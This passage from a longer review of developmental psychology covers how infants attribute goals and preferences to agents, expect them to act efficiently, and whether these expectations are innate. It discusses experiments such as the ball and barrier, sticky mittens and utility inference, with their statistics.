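Only the infants who had seen a necessary detour expected the block to stay with its old object. Hernik and Southgate conclude that infants who see one toy and no detour don't form this expectation because they never attributed a goal. Returning to the same object does not seem to be enough for infants to attribute one, perhaps because the agent in these experiments typically repeats the same movement, which may be too mechanical to look persistent.

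The groups were small, and the differences between the wall group and each of the others only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038 and p = 0.048). The detour is evidence that the block had a goal, but not that the goal was this particular object, since a block seeking any object would also go around the wall. The infants seem to have assumed that the goal was the object the block had already pursued. A strong expectation that goals are tied to particular objects would lead them to assume this, once they had some reason to think the block had a goal.

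### One person's goal and another's

Someone who sees Tom take an apple every morning will expect him to take one tomorrow, but won't necessarily expect his wife to do the same. Yun uses this example to introduce preferences, which rank one thing above another and tend to last, whereas a goal may concern a single object and be brief. Both goals and preferences can be specific to one person.

In *Infants track action goals within and across agents*, Buresh and Woodward (2007) tested whether infants expect one person to share another's goal. Thirteen-month-olds watched either a man or a woman repeatedly choose one of two toys. The toys then switched places, and all the infants saw the man choose. Those who had watched the man from the start looked longer when he chose the other toy. Those who had watched the woman looked equally long whichever toy he chose, so they apparently did not expect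 him to share her goal.

But the new face might have distracted the infants. To test this, Buresh and Woodward repeated the change of person and added a made-up word. The woman said "a modi" as she picked up her toy, and the man later used the same word. This time the infants looked longer when he picked up the other toy. They could handle a change of person, and they treated a word as something that people share. When nobody used the word, they again had no expectation about the man's choice.

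The results at 9 months are less clear. These infants also looked equally long after the person changed, but even those who watched the same person throughout looked longer at the new choice only in the first pair of test trials. The word made no difference. The infants may have restricted the goal to one person, or the experiment may have been too hard.

Yun tried to remove the distraction by keeping two women in view throughout, one in a yellow shirt and one in a blue. One woman chose between a frog and a car while the other looked down. The women exchanged shirts before the test. Some infants then saw the same woman choose in a different shirt, while others saw the other woman choose in the familiar shirt. The change of shirt made a larger visual difference than the change of woman, at about 22 million units of colour difference compared with 16 million.

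Ten-month-olds tied the choice to the person rather than the shirt. When the same woman chose in a new shirt, they looked for a total of 35.7 seconds on trials where she took the other toy and 25.1 seconds on trials where she took the original one. When the other woman chose, the totals were 26.2 and 24.6 seconds, not a reliable difference. With fewer than 16 infants in each group, this evidence is modest, but novelty alone would have produced the opposite pattern. Seven infants younger than 8 months looked longer when the other woman, wearing the familiar shirt, took the other toy, as if they had been following the shirt. Yun found this only after dividing a small sample by age, so it is only suggestive.

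Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, tested whether infants extend one person's preference to other people and to other objects of the same kind. Thirteen-month-olds in China saw a person prefer one object to another of a different shape. The objects then changed places and colours, and both the original person and a new one made choices. The infants looked longer when the original person took the object she had passed over. They extended her preference to an object of a new colour but not to the new person.

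Knowing that two people want different things is harder than not expecting them to want the same thing. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested the harder skill with 14- and 18-month-olds in *Early Reasoning About Desires*. The experimenter tasted two foods, looked happy about one and disgusted by the other, and then asked the child for some food. The foods were broccoli and Goldfish crackers, and most of the children preferred the crackers, according to *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan and Denison, 2015).

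When an experimenter liked broccoli, 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli, even though they preferred crackers themselves. Fourteen-month-olds tended to give her crackers, the food they liked, although even 13-month-olds can avoid assuming that a man shares a woman's goal.

Infants in the looking experiments can succeed by having no expectation about the second person, whereas children in the food experiment must remember what the experimenter liked, set aside their own taste and choose accordingly. Toddlers of 14 months can tell which of two toys a person is reaching for and still fail to help her get it. When children this age choose crackers in the food experiment, they may therefore be having trouble using someone else's preference rather than believing that everyone likes crackers. The looking experiments, however, don't show that infants understand tastes as adults do.

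### From one room to another

Even when a goal is tied to one person, it may change with the setting. Sommerville and Crane studied this in *Ten-month-old infants use prior information to identify an actor's goal* (2009). The action they used, pulling a cloth to bring a toy within reach, is ambiguous to young infants, who may not realize that the person wants the toy and not the cloth. Woo (2023) notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that infants aged 5 to 10 months understand a direct reach more readily than an action with an intermediate step.

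According to the University of Washington, where Sommerville and Crane worked, forty-eight infants first saw a research assistant pick up one of two plastic toys, a frog or a fish, five times, saying "Wow!" The toys then lay out of her reach on cloths of different colours, and she pulled the cloth under the toy she had chosen before. Once the infants had lost interest, she changed either the toy she was after or the cloth she pulled.

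Half the infants watched the cloth-pulling in the room where they had seen her choose. They looked longer at a change of toy than at a change of cloth, which suggests that they had used her earlier choice to make sense of the new action. The other half moved to a different room and looked equally long at both changes. In a second experiment, some infants left the room for 30 seconds and came back, which took as long as changing rooms. They still looked longer at the change of toy, so the equal looking in the first experiment was due to the new room rather than the interruption.

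Sommerville offers two explanations. Ten-month-olds may be unable to apply what they learned in one place to another, or they may be more reluctant than adults to assume that people behave the same way everywhere. Yun describes later work, unpublished at the time, that favours the second explanation. Ten-month-olds watched a person choose a toy in one room and then choose again in another, this time by reaching directly. When she had only said "Look. Wow!" about the toy in the first room, the infants showed no expectation in the second. When she had said that she liked it, they looked longer if she then took the other toy.

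In another version, the person picked up a toy, said "Yuck" and said that she hated it. The infants then looked longer in the new room when she took that same toy again. If her remarks had only made the first choice more memorable, the infants would have shown the opposite pattern. Infants of this age can apparently carry a person's preference over to a new room when they have a reason to think that it will last. The "I like" remark had a stronger effect on infants who understood more words.

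### What each expectation removes

Suppose five different toys lie in five places. Before anyone moves, a person might want one of the five toys or one of the five places, which makes ten possible goals. An observer who is certain that goals concern objects has five to consider and can also ignore repeated movements. If two of the toys are trucks and the observer thinks of goals as kinds of object, four remain.

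Tying goals to particular agents has the opposite effect. With five toys and three people, there are five possibilities if everyone must want the same toy, but 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 if each person may want a different one. The observer has ruled out nothing that any one person might want, and has to watch each of them separately. She avoids wrongly predicting Jenny's breakfast from Tom's, but she risks learning too little from others. For example, she may fail to expect the tenth person at a bus stop to board a bus that the other nine have boarded.

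Expecting a person's goal to last shortens the list of possibilities further. If a person's favourite among the five toys could differ in each of three rooms, there would be 125 possible combinations, but only five if the favourite stayed the same. Ten-month-olds who see a choice without a stated preference do not seem to expect the goal to last when the room changes.

The object-goal expectation is wrong about a man who walks to the same chair by a reading-room window every morning because he wants the light. If the cleaners swap his chair with one near the door, an observer who relies on the expectation will look for him by the door, but he will go to the window. His walking there is some evidence for a place goal, but not proof, since a man with a bad back might follow the one chair that suits him. An observer as biased towards objects as the one who watched the ball and the bear would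 need to see him return to the window twice before favouring the place.

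## The expectation that agents act efficiently

The infants in Hernik and Southgate's study expected a block to keep going to the same object only if they had seen it go around a wall in its way. They seem to have held the efficiency expectation, which is that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means its surroundings allow. In most infant experiments the most efficient means is the shortest path, but efficiency can also mean less physical effort, fewer steps, less mental effort or less danger.

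The expectation that agents act efficiently lets an observer infer what an agent wants from what it does. A man who walks around a long flower bed to a bench probably wants to reach the bench, because the detour is the quickest way there. If he walks the same curve across an empty lawn, the bench is a less likely goal. As Schachner and Carey (2013) explain, movements that would be an inefficient way to achieve a goal are evidence that the agent does not have that goal.

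### The teleological stance

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose that one-year-olds interpret behaviour by relating the action, the goal, and the constraints that the surroundings impose. They call this the teleological stance, after the Greek word for an end or purpose. An observer who assumes that the action is the most efficient way to reach the goal under those constraints can work out any one of the three from the other two. Csibra illustrates this with a bottle of wine in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003).

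| The observer knows | The observer infers | With a bottle of wine |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the surroundings | The action | Someone who wants wine from a corked bottle will pull out the cork, but not if the glasses are already full |
| The action and the surroundings | The goal | Someone who pulls the cork out of a full bottle wants to get at the wine |
| The action and the goal | The surroundings | If someone drills a corkscrew into a bottle to get at the wine, there must be a cork in it |

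Infants could make all three inferences without thinking about minds. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. They argue that explanations that mention mental states develop out of those that mention only goals. Both kinds predict the same actions when the agent knows its surroundings, but different actions when it is mistaken or cannot see something. Baillargeon and colleagues disagree about this order of development because they hold that infants are born able to infer mental states.

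### The ball and the barrier

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested the inference from goal and surroundings to action. Csibra, who took part in the study, describes the procedure:

1. Infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle and come to rest against a second ball.
2. The experimenters removed the obstacle.
3. The infants saw two test events. In one, the ball made its old jump over what was now empty space. In the other, it went straight to the second ball, which it had never done before.

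The infants looked longer at the old jump, although it was more familiar. They apparently expected the ball to take the shorter path once it was open.

The infants might just have enjoyed watching jumps, so a control group saw the same jump with the obstacle standing behind the moving ball, where it blocked nothing. Both groups saw the same movements and the same test events, and the only difference was whether the jump had been needed. The control infants looked about equally long at both test events. Csibra reports the same pattern at 9 months. The studies also included 6-month-olds, but he claims the effect only for the older infants.

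Csibra describes an experiment on goal inference in which 12-month-olds watched a chase. A small ball passed through a narrow gap between two barriers, and a bigger ball went around the barriers and followed it off the screen. The infants never saw the big ball catch the small one. After the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still went around than if it went through. Other infants, who saw the small ball stop at the end of the chase, looked longer if the big ball went past it than if it stopped alongside. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, also conclude that infants can work out the rational ending of a goal-directed movement.

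In the third inference, infants use an action and its goal to infer the surroundings. Infants of 12 months watched a ball jump towards another ball while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the screen was removed, they looked longer if the space was empty than if it held an obstacle. An empty space is physically possible, so the infants must have had another reason to expect an obstacle, and the jump was the only evidence for one.

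Efficiency also affects how infants interpret people. In another experiment that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out a toy. After the toys changed boxes, the infants looked longer when the hand touched the old box, suggesting that they expected it to go to the toy's new box. If the toys had been in front of the boxes from the start, so that opening one was pointless, infants did not form this expectation.

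Gergely and others found related evidence that does not depend on looking times. Most 14-month-olds who watched a person switch on a light with her forehead while her hands were free later did the same. When she was holding a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority copied her. The rest seem to have concluded that she used her head because her hands were busy, and that they could use their own hands.

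### Efficient paths or merely straight ones

In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, Premack and Premack (1997) accept that Gergely and colleagues' infants attributed a goal to the ball, but not that the infants judged it to be rational. In their view, infants expect a thing with a goal to adjust its movements when its target moves or a barrier disappears. They count this as motor competence, because turning left when the target turns left takes no reasoning. They also ask how infants would interpret a ball that jumps higher than it needs to, or a person who cleans her glasses as she walks. They say that no theory at the time could predict which of these paths would make an infant attribute a goal.

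Infants' reaction to the jumping ball could have an even simpler explanation. They might know only that agents go straight to things when nothing is in the way. The old jump would then surprise them once the obstacle was gone, even if they never compared how much effort each path takes.

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested the simpler rule about straight lines by making both test paths curved, so that the rule would not favour either. A red ball with eyes and a smile headed for a blue cone until a barrier fell in front of it. The ball then backed away and jumped over the barrier. In the opening scenes the barriers were 3, 5 or 6 units high, and the ball always jumped 3.5 units higher than the barrier. At the test the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball jumped either 4.5 units, which was new to the infants, or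 9.5 units, which they had seen before.

The 6-month-olds looked longer at the high jump. All the jumps took 0.9 seconds, so the high one was also faster, and its speed might have attracted the infants. Liu and Spelke tested this in a second experiment that kept the ball's movements the same but had every barrier fall beyond the cone, out of the ball's way. Infants in this experiment did not look longer at the high jump.

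*Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first experiment over video calls, with infants watching the animations at home. The last column of the table shows how much longer infants looked at the high jump, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Infants | High jump | Low jump | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in the way | 20, aged about 6 months | 16.2 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 0.46 |
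| Barrier beyond the goal | 20, aged about 6 months | 11.2 seconds | 12.8 seconds | −0.13 |
| Barrier in the way, online | 27, aged 6 to 13 months | 19.7 seconds | 14.1 seconds | 0.61 |

The replication is evidence that infants expect agents to act efficiently within the first year of life. It does not show that they do so at six months, because its infants were 10.4 months old on average and it did not repeat the control experiment. The difference between Liu and Spelke's two original experiments was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but not after they left out one unusually influential infant (p = 0.081).

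### Scott and Baillargeon's critical test

Infants may look longer at a ball that leaps far over a tiny barrier because the sight is odd, whether or not they care about efficiency. Scott and Baillargeon (2013), in *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?*, point out that all the earlier experiments included an action of this kind. They distinguish two possible explanations for the longer looking. Infants may know from experience which actions are common and be surprised by inefficient ones because they are rare. Or they may be able to reason about efficiency but do so only when something strange needs explaining.

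The test used only ordinary actions. In the opening trials, 16-month-olds watched a woman choose between two identical toy pigs, each on a support. She pulled one support towards her and took the pig, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, so she evidently wanted a pig and did not mind which. Then one pig was placed under a transparent cover and the other in an open transparent container. Getting the covered pig took three steps (pull, lift, grasp), while getting the other took two. Infants looked longer when the woman reached for the support with the covered pig.

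Infants might have preferred looking at the cover, or considered which pig they themselves could reach. In one control group, a toy apple replaced one of the pigs, and the woman always chose the apple. When the apple went under the cover, infants expected her to make the extra effort. In another group, the two pigs were in covers or containers that opened towards the woman or away from her. Infants expected her to choose the pig that was easier for her to reach, although it was harder for them.

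In a second experiment, Scott and Baillargeon kept the physical effort the same and varied the mental effort. One pig was under a transparent cover and the other under an opaque one. The woman could reach both with the same movements, but a pig she could see should have been easier to keep in mind. A small screen kept the infants from seeing the pig under the transparent cover, so they could see neither pig. They still expected her to choose the one she could see.

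| What the woman chose between | Looking when she chose the harder one | Looking when she chose the easier one |
|---|---|---|
| Covered pig or pig in an open container | 19.7 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Covered apple (preferred) or pig in an open container | 13.1 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Pigs behind openings facing away from her or towards her | 17.9 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Pig under an opaque cover or a transparent one | 14.1 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
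| Apple (preferred) under an opaque cover or pig under a transparent one | 9.3 seconds | 15.8 seconds |

These results are good evidence against both explanations, since no action in the test was rare or strange. They also count against the idea that infants compare only path lengths. But each average comes from just eight infants. The effects are about 1.4 standard deviations, nearly five times the average that Kunin and colleagues found across 76 studies. Effects that large in groups that small usually shrink when researchers repeat the experiment.

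The claim about mental effort is the less certain of the two, because infants may simply expect people to reach for what they can see. Either way, the infants were tracking what the woman could see, which goes beyond the physical constraints in the teleological stance. This does not refute Csibra, who suggests that children begin to combine goals with mental states during their second year.

A sceptic could argue that 16-month-olds have learned that people choose what is easier, from often watching them take the nearest cup or the uncovered biscuit. This objection concerns where the expectation of efficiency comes from, not whether infants have it, because an infant who has learned that rule expects efficiency.

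### From cost to value

If infants expect a woman to lift a cover for the toy she prefers, they might also be able to reason in the other direction and infer from her effort how much she wants it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested this with 80 infants. They start from a simple equation:

utility = reward − cost

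In what psychologists call a naive utility calculus, people assume that an agent tries to maximize its reward minus its cost. The reward depends on the goal, and the cost depends on the action taken to reach it. An observer can predict an agent's actions from the rewards and costs, or infer the rewards from its actions. In Liu and colleagues' model, the agent is more likely to choose the better option but doesn't always do so.

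In the first experiment, a circle could go to a square or a triangle, but each time a barrier fell in its path. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one. Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the circle jumps only when the reward is greater than the effort. Then the square is worth between 1 and 2 units to it, and the triangle between 2 and 3. If both are on level ground at the same distance, the circle should choose the triangle.

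The infants expected the circle to choose the triangle. They looked for 28.4 seconds when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. They could not have based this expectation on how often the circle had reached each target, because it had reached both equally often.

High jumps are also longer and faster than low ones, so infants might have attended to distance or speed. To control for both, Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness in the second experiment. In the third, the circle jumped over gaps in the floor, and the jumps had equal height and duration so that infants could not rely on height. Infants again looked longer when the circle chose the target for which it had done less. The similar effects in the three experiments (0.50, 0.41 and 0.40 standard deviations) suggest that infants have a general notion of cost, though Liu and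 colleagues don't know whether it is closer to a feeling of exertion or to an intuitive idea of physical work.

However, infants could work out which shape the circle preferred without knowing that taller barriers take more effort to cross. The circle crossed a medium barrier for the triangle but refused one for the square, so comparing those two scenes would be enough. The same is true of the ramps and the gaps. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that infants infer preferences from which obstacles an agent will overcome than that they measure effort on a continuous scale.

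Before the third experiment's opening scenes, infants saw a ball roll over the edge of each gap and shatter, so they may have thought that a wide gap was dangerous as well as tiring to jump. Changing a trench's depth but not its width would separate danger from effort, because a deeper trench is worse to fall into but takes no more effort to jump. Liu and colleagues left open whether infants treat risk as a cost. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), Liu, Pepe and others report that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

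Infants can infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it, which makes it harder to test whether they expect an agent to choose the easier of two goals. In a 2020 experiment by Schlingloff and others, an agent could jump a low wall to reach one object or a higher wall to reach another. Ten-month-olds looked equally long whichever it chose. They may have been unable to compare the options, or they may have concluded that the agent valued the object behind the higher wall enough to make the harder jump. Scott and Baillargeon avoided this ambiguity by first showing that the woman had no favourite pig.

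Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, tried again with 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months. An agent faced two identical balls behind open doorways, one near and one far. The video froze after the agent began to move, and an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked. Of the time they spent looking at either ball, the infants spent 61% on the nearer one. When there were no balls, the nearer doorway got 54%.

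The first figure was clearly above chance, with a Bayes factor of 74, meaning the data were 74 times as probable if infants favoured the nearer ball as if they did not. The second was not above chance. The direct comparison between the two had a Bayes factor of 0.8, which gave no evidence that the balls made a difference. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues had planned both analyses in advance, and only one supported their prediction. They also point out that infants may have searched outwards from the agent and stopped at the first ball they found. To rule this out, an experiment would need a ball that is close to the agent but hard to reach.

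### Agents that have behaved inefficiently

In Gergely and colleagues' control group, infants who watched a ball jump for no reason had no expectation about what it would do next. Liu and Spelke found the same result in their second experiment, and they list several other studies that did too, including a 2013 study by Skerry, Carey and Spelke. On the teleological account, infants attribute no goal to the ball because no goal makes the jump efficient, so they have no basis for predicting its next move. Or they may decide the ball is irrational and give up predicting it.

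Premack and Premack object that if an agent must be rational to have a goal, there can be no irrational agents. Yet a drunk man weaving his way home plainly has a goal. An observer who stopped attributing goals to anyone who took a roundabout path would also lose much useful information, because people often dawdle or take a wrong turn and then act efficiently.

Liu and Spelke noticed that the earlier studies tested infants without changing what stood in the agent's way. In their third experiment, 20 six-month-olds first watched the red ball jump needlessly, with every barrier falling beyond the cone. Then, for the first time, a low barrier fell between the ball and the cone. The infants looked at the high jump for 12.5 seconds and at the low one for 10.2. The effect (0.52 standard deviations) was about as large as for infants who had seen the ball act efficiently all along.

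In the opening scenes, the ball still jumped higher when the barrier was taller, so infants could have learned to expect this. But the infants in the second experiment saw the same scenes, and they were not surprised by a high jump when the low barrier was beyond the cone. If they had learned to expect the height of the jump to match the height of the barrier, that jump would have surprised them too.

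Liu and Spelke conclude that infants hold what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a general assumption that guides what they expect in new cases. On this account, infants who see the ball jump needlessly stop expecting it to act efficiently in that setting, but they apply the assumption again when the setting changes. This is compatible with the earlier results because none of those studies gave an inefficient agent a new obstacle. The disagreement is over how broadly infants lose the expectation, and Liu and Spelke's evidence is one experiment with 20 infants, which the online replication did not repeat.

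Jumping when there is no obstacle is not necessarily irrational, either. Schachner and Carey point out that people all over the world watch dances and rituals. A dancer leaps across a stage for the sake of the movement, not to reach the other side quickly, and someone may exaggerate a movement to communicate with a viewer. Similarly, a ball that jumps on an open floor might be jumping for its own sake, and might still jump efficiently over a barrier when its goal is to reach a cone.

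In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that people expect each agent to be efficient relative to its own usual way of moving. Observers would then still expect some efficiency from an inefficient agent, but would adjust for how it usually moves. A high jump should be less surprising from a ball that has always jumped needlessly than from one that has jumped only when it had to. The raw looking times fit this idea, since infants looked 4.9 seconds longer at the high jump when the ball had been efficient and 2.3 seconds longer when it had not. But the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

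## How much of this is innate

By six months, infants expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy and a ball to jump no higher than necessary. But by then they have watched people for half a year and begun to grasp things themselves, so these results do not show whether the expectations are innate or learned. To find out, psychologists study infants who cannot yet reach for objects, usually at about three months old.

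### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an expectation innate may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Infants have the expectation at birth | Newborns pass a test of it |
| Infants have it before the relevant experience of their own, such as reaching | Infants who cannot yet reach pass without any training |
| Infants do not learn it by observing agents | Newborns, or animals that have never seen an agent, pass |
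| All humans have it | Infants pass in societies that raise children in very different ways |

An infant could learn about reaching by watching her parents long before she can reach, which would make the second claim true and the third false. All humans could learn the same thing, because adults everywhere pick up objects in front of babies. Even an expectation present at birth might have been learned. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, cite evidence that fetuses at 22 weeks move their hands differently depending on where the hand will end up. They also describe a theory that infants learn about efficient reaching from their own movements, perhaps starting in the womb.

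Here, an innate expectation about agents means one that infants don't learn from experience of agents, either by acting themselves or by watching other people. It doesn't have to be universal.

### Sticky mittens

If infants learn about goals from their own actions, as Woodward holds, practice at getting hold of things should change what they expect of other people. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, tested this with 30 infants:

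1. The infant sat at a table with a small bear and a ball and could touch them with bare hands for three minutes.
2. An experimenter put Velcro mittens on the infant's hands. For 200 seconds, the infant could pick up the toys, which were also covered in Velcro, by swiping at them.
3. The infant watched Woodward's reaching experiment, with the hand in a similar mitten.

Half the infants used the mittens to play with the toys before watching the reaching experiment, and the other half did so afterwards. Of the 15 who had already used the mittens, 11 looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who had not.

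Infants who spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with the mittens showed a larger effect (a correlation of 0.57). The effect was only weakly correlated with the time they spent just looking at the toys (0.18) and with their handling of the toys with bare hands (0.13). But with a group of 15, the true correlation behind the 0.57 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the differences between these three correlations may be due to chance.

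The infants also saw a mitten make toys move, and Sommerville and colleagues left open whether watching this would have been enough. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, paired each of 30 infants who used the mittens with another infant who only watched an experimenter use one. The watchers saw the experimenter handle the toys for 66 seconds on average, while the other infants handled them for 50. Only the infants who had used the mittens later looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, by about 5.5 seconds. The groups were not perfectly matched, because the watchers saw a median of 3 separate contacts with the toys and the others made a median of 6.5.

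Another 30 infants practised with a block and a smiley face, then watched a hand reach for the ball or the bear. They showed no expectation about which toy it would reach for. Gerson and Woodward conclude that the benefits of brief practice do not generalise widely, but the difference between these infants and those who had practised with the ball and the bear was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

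The mittens may not even teach infants to reach. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found five studies with independent data on reaching and grasping. Two reported an improvement straight after training, one only two months later, and two found none. The effects on infants' understanding of other people were more consistent. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six studies that found them, although one gave infants no training. If infants get better at understanding other people's reaches without getting better at reaching, they must have learned something else from the mittens.

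Practice can still help older infants. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, trained nine-month-olds to use a tool and found that this improved their understanding of other people's actions, particularly among infants who were less skilled before training. Such results show that experience adds to what infants know, but not that infants first get the idea of a goal from experience.

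### Efficiency without practice at detours

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, tested whether infants who had used sticky mittens would expect another person to reach efficiently. The practice could not have taught them this, because they practised on a table with no barriers. They then watched a version of Gergely and colleagues' barrier experiment in which a person reached over a barrier for a ball. Once the barrier was gone, the hand either went straight to the ball or repeated its earlier arc.

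In three groups of 20 three-month-olds, those who had used sticky mittens looked longer at the pointless arc, while those who had worn mittens without Velcro and those with no training did not. Skerry and colleagues then trained 52 more infants with sticky mittens. Infants who had seen the barrier in the way also looked longer at the arc, but those who had seen it behind the ball, where it blocked nothing, did not (p = 0.045 for the difference).

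The infants had met no obstacles during practice, so they could hardly have learned there that people make detours only when they have to. Skerry and colleagues suggest that infants already expected efficiency and that practice helped them see what the reach was for. On this view, before practice the infants had the likelihood in Bayes' rule, a theory of how people pursue goals, but had not considered that the goal might be to get the ball. Skerry and colleagues accept that infants may have learned to expect efficiency by watching people during their first three months. They think it less likely that infants learned it from their own movements, which are very limited at that age.

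### Making the goal visible

If prereaching infants only need help to see what a reach is for, a clear effect on the object might help them as much as mittens do. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 untrained three-month-olds videos of the same kind of reach over a barrier. In some, the person picked up the ball, and in others, the ball lit up and made a soft sound when the person's fingers touched it.

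| What infants saw in the opening scenes | Infants | Looking at the pointless arc | Looking at the direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Ball lights up when touched | 20 | 15.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Ball lights up when touched, but the barrier is not in the way | 20 | 8.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
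| Hand stops short and the ball lights up half a second later | 20 | 15.3 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Ball lights up when touched (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Hand stops short and the ball lights up later (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Infants looked clearly longer at the pointless arc only when the hand seemed to cause the light and the barrier had been in the hand's way. A gap of two centimetres and half a second removed the effect. Liu and colleagues preregistered the replication, and the experimenters did not know which videos the infants were watching. The difference between touching the ball and stopping short was again significant (p = 0.003), which makes this the firmest result on prereaching infants.

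Infants also looked slightly longer at the arc when a bare hand picked up the ball, but the result was barely significant. Across these experiments and an earlier one, the effect grew as the hand became easier to see, from mitten to glove to bare skin. Liu and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but it suggests that mittens on the actor's hand may have made untrained infants seem to understand less than they did.

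They also argue that sticky mittens don't teach infants what a goal is, because what infants learn from them generalizes both too little and too much. Trained infants expect a goal only of someone who wears the same mittens and touches the same toys, yet those who practised without barriers also form expectations about reaching over barriers.

These results are good evidence that infants need no practice at reaching to understand something about how people reach, but they do not settle what infants understand. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, infants may notice obstacles that lie in the path of an action with a visible effect, and look longer because one has vanished from a familiar scene. This would not require them to expect efficiency. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how wasteful the reach is, as Liu and Spelke did with jumps shown to six-month-olds.

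The results also don't rule out that infants have learned from watching people. Robson and Kuhlmeier point out that the actions infants see most often in their first months are directed at themselves, such as feeding, changing and picking up. Infants as young as two months adjust their posture when their mother is about to pick them up. By three months, they have therefore had many chances to learn that hands move towards things and affect them on contact.

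### An object goal or a place goal

The object-goal expectation seems to depend more on learning. Woo tested three-month-olds with a version of Woodward's experiment in which the toys changed colour when a hand touched one of them. Because the original opening scenes fit an object goal and a place goal equally well, Woo added versions that distinguish the two. In one, the person always reached for the same toy as it moved between two places. In another, he always reached to the same place, whichever of two toys was there.

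| What the person did in the opening scenes | Looking when he went to a different object | Looking when he went to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reached for one toy in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Reached for one toy in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Reached for two toys in one place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Reached for two toys in one place, then changed seats before the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
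| Let his hand fall on one toy in two places while looking away | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

The infants learned whichever goal the evidence supported. When the person changed seats, his hand had to take a new path to either side, so the infants had learned more than a movement. They formed no expectation when he looked away and his arm dropped passively, landing with the back of his hand on the toy, even though he touched the same toy each time and it changed colour as before. They were therefore not just tracking which toy a hand would touch, but the experiment cannot show whether his gaze, the passive movement or the use of the back of his hand mattered.

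When the evidence was ambiguous, the infants looked equally long at both outcomes, like the ball-and-bear observer who started with even odds. Six-month-olds behave more like the observer who favoured objects from the start. Infants may therefore understand that people's actions have goals before they expect those goals to be objects. They could learn to expect objects between three and six months, as they see more reaches and begin to make their own. Woo suggests that children likewise learn that walking is usually directed at places.

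This order of development is plausible but not certain. The equal looking times are compatible with a preference for object goals of up to about a third of a standard deviation, as large as the average effect in Kunin and colleagues' analysis of infant studies. The difference between the ambiguous version and the version with one toy in two places was barely significant (p = 0.049). Woo also ran the ambiguous version in a laboratory and the others over video calls. The version in which the person changed seats partly addresses this concern because, like the laboratory version, it used both of his hands at the test, and infants still formed an expectation.

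### Pooling the prereaching studies

In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2023) combined data on individual infants from eight papers, covering 650 infants aged two to four months in 30 experimental conditions. They excluded 31 infants whose looking times had an unusually large influence on the results.

In experiments on which object or place a person wants, opening scenes that made the goal unambiguous increased looking at the unexpected outcome by an estimated 3.4 seconds, with a 90% interval from 0.6 to 6.5. Sticky-mittens training added about 1 second, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 3.1, so training may have added nothing.

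The analysis seems to favour clear evidence over practice, but it is not an independent check on Woo's conclusion. Only three of the 18 conditions in this part had an unambiguous goal, and two of them came from Woo's experiments. The data did not include the original sticky-mittens study, and one of the three trained groups had practised with different toys. Liu and Almeida also fitted a model that allowed for more differences between papers and experiments. In that model, the intervals for all the features included zero, although a statistical comparison favoured the simpler model.

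To study whether infants expect agents to act efficiently, Liu, Brooks and Spelke pooled their five experiments with the five by Skerry and colleagues. They found that infants were sensitive to obstacles without training, but more reliably so if they had used mittens or could see the hand cause an effect.

### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

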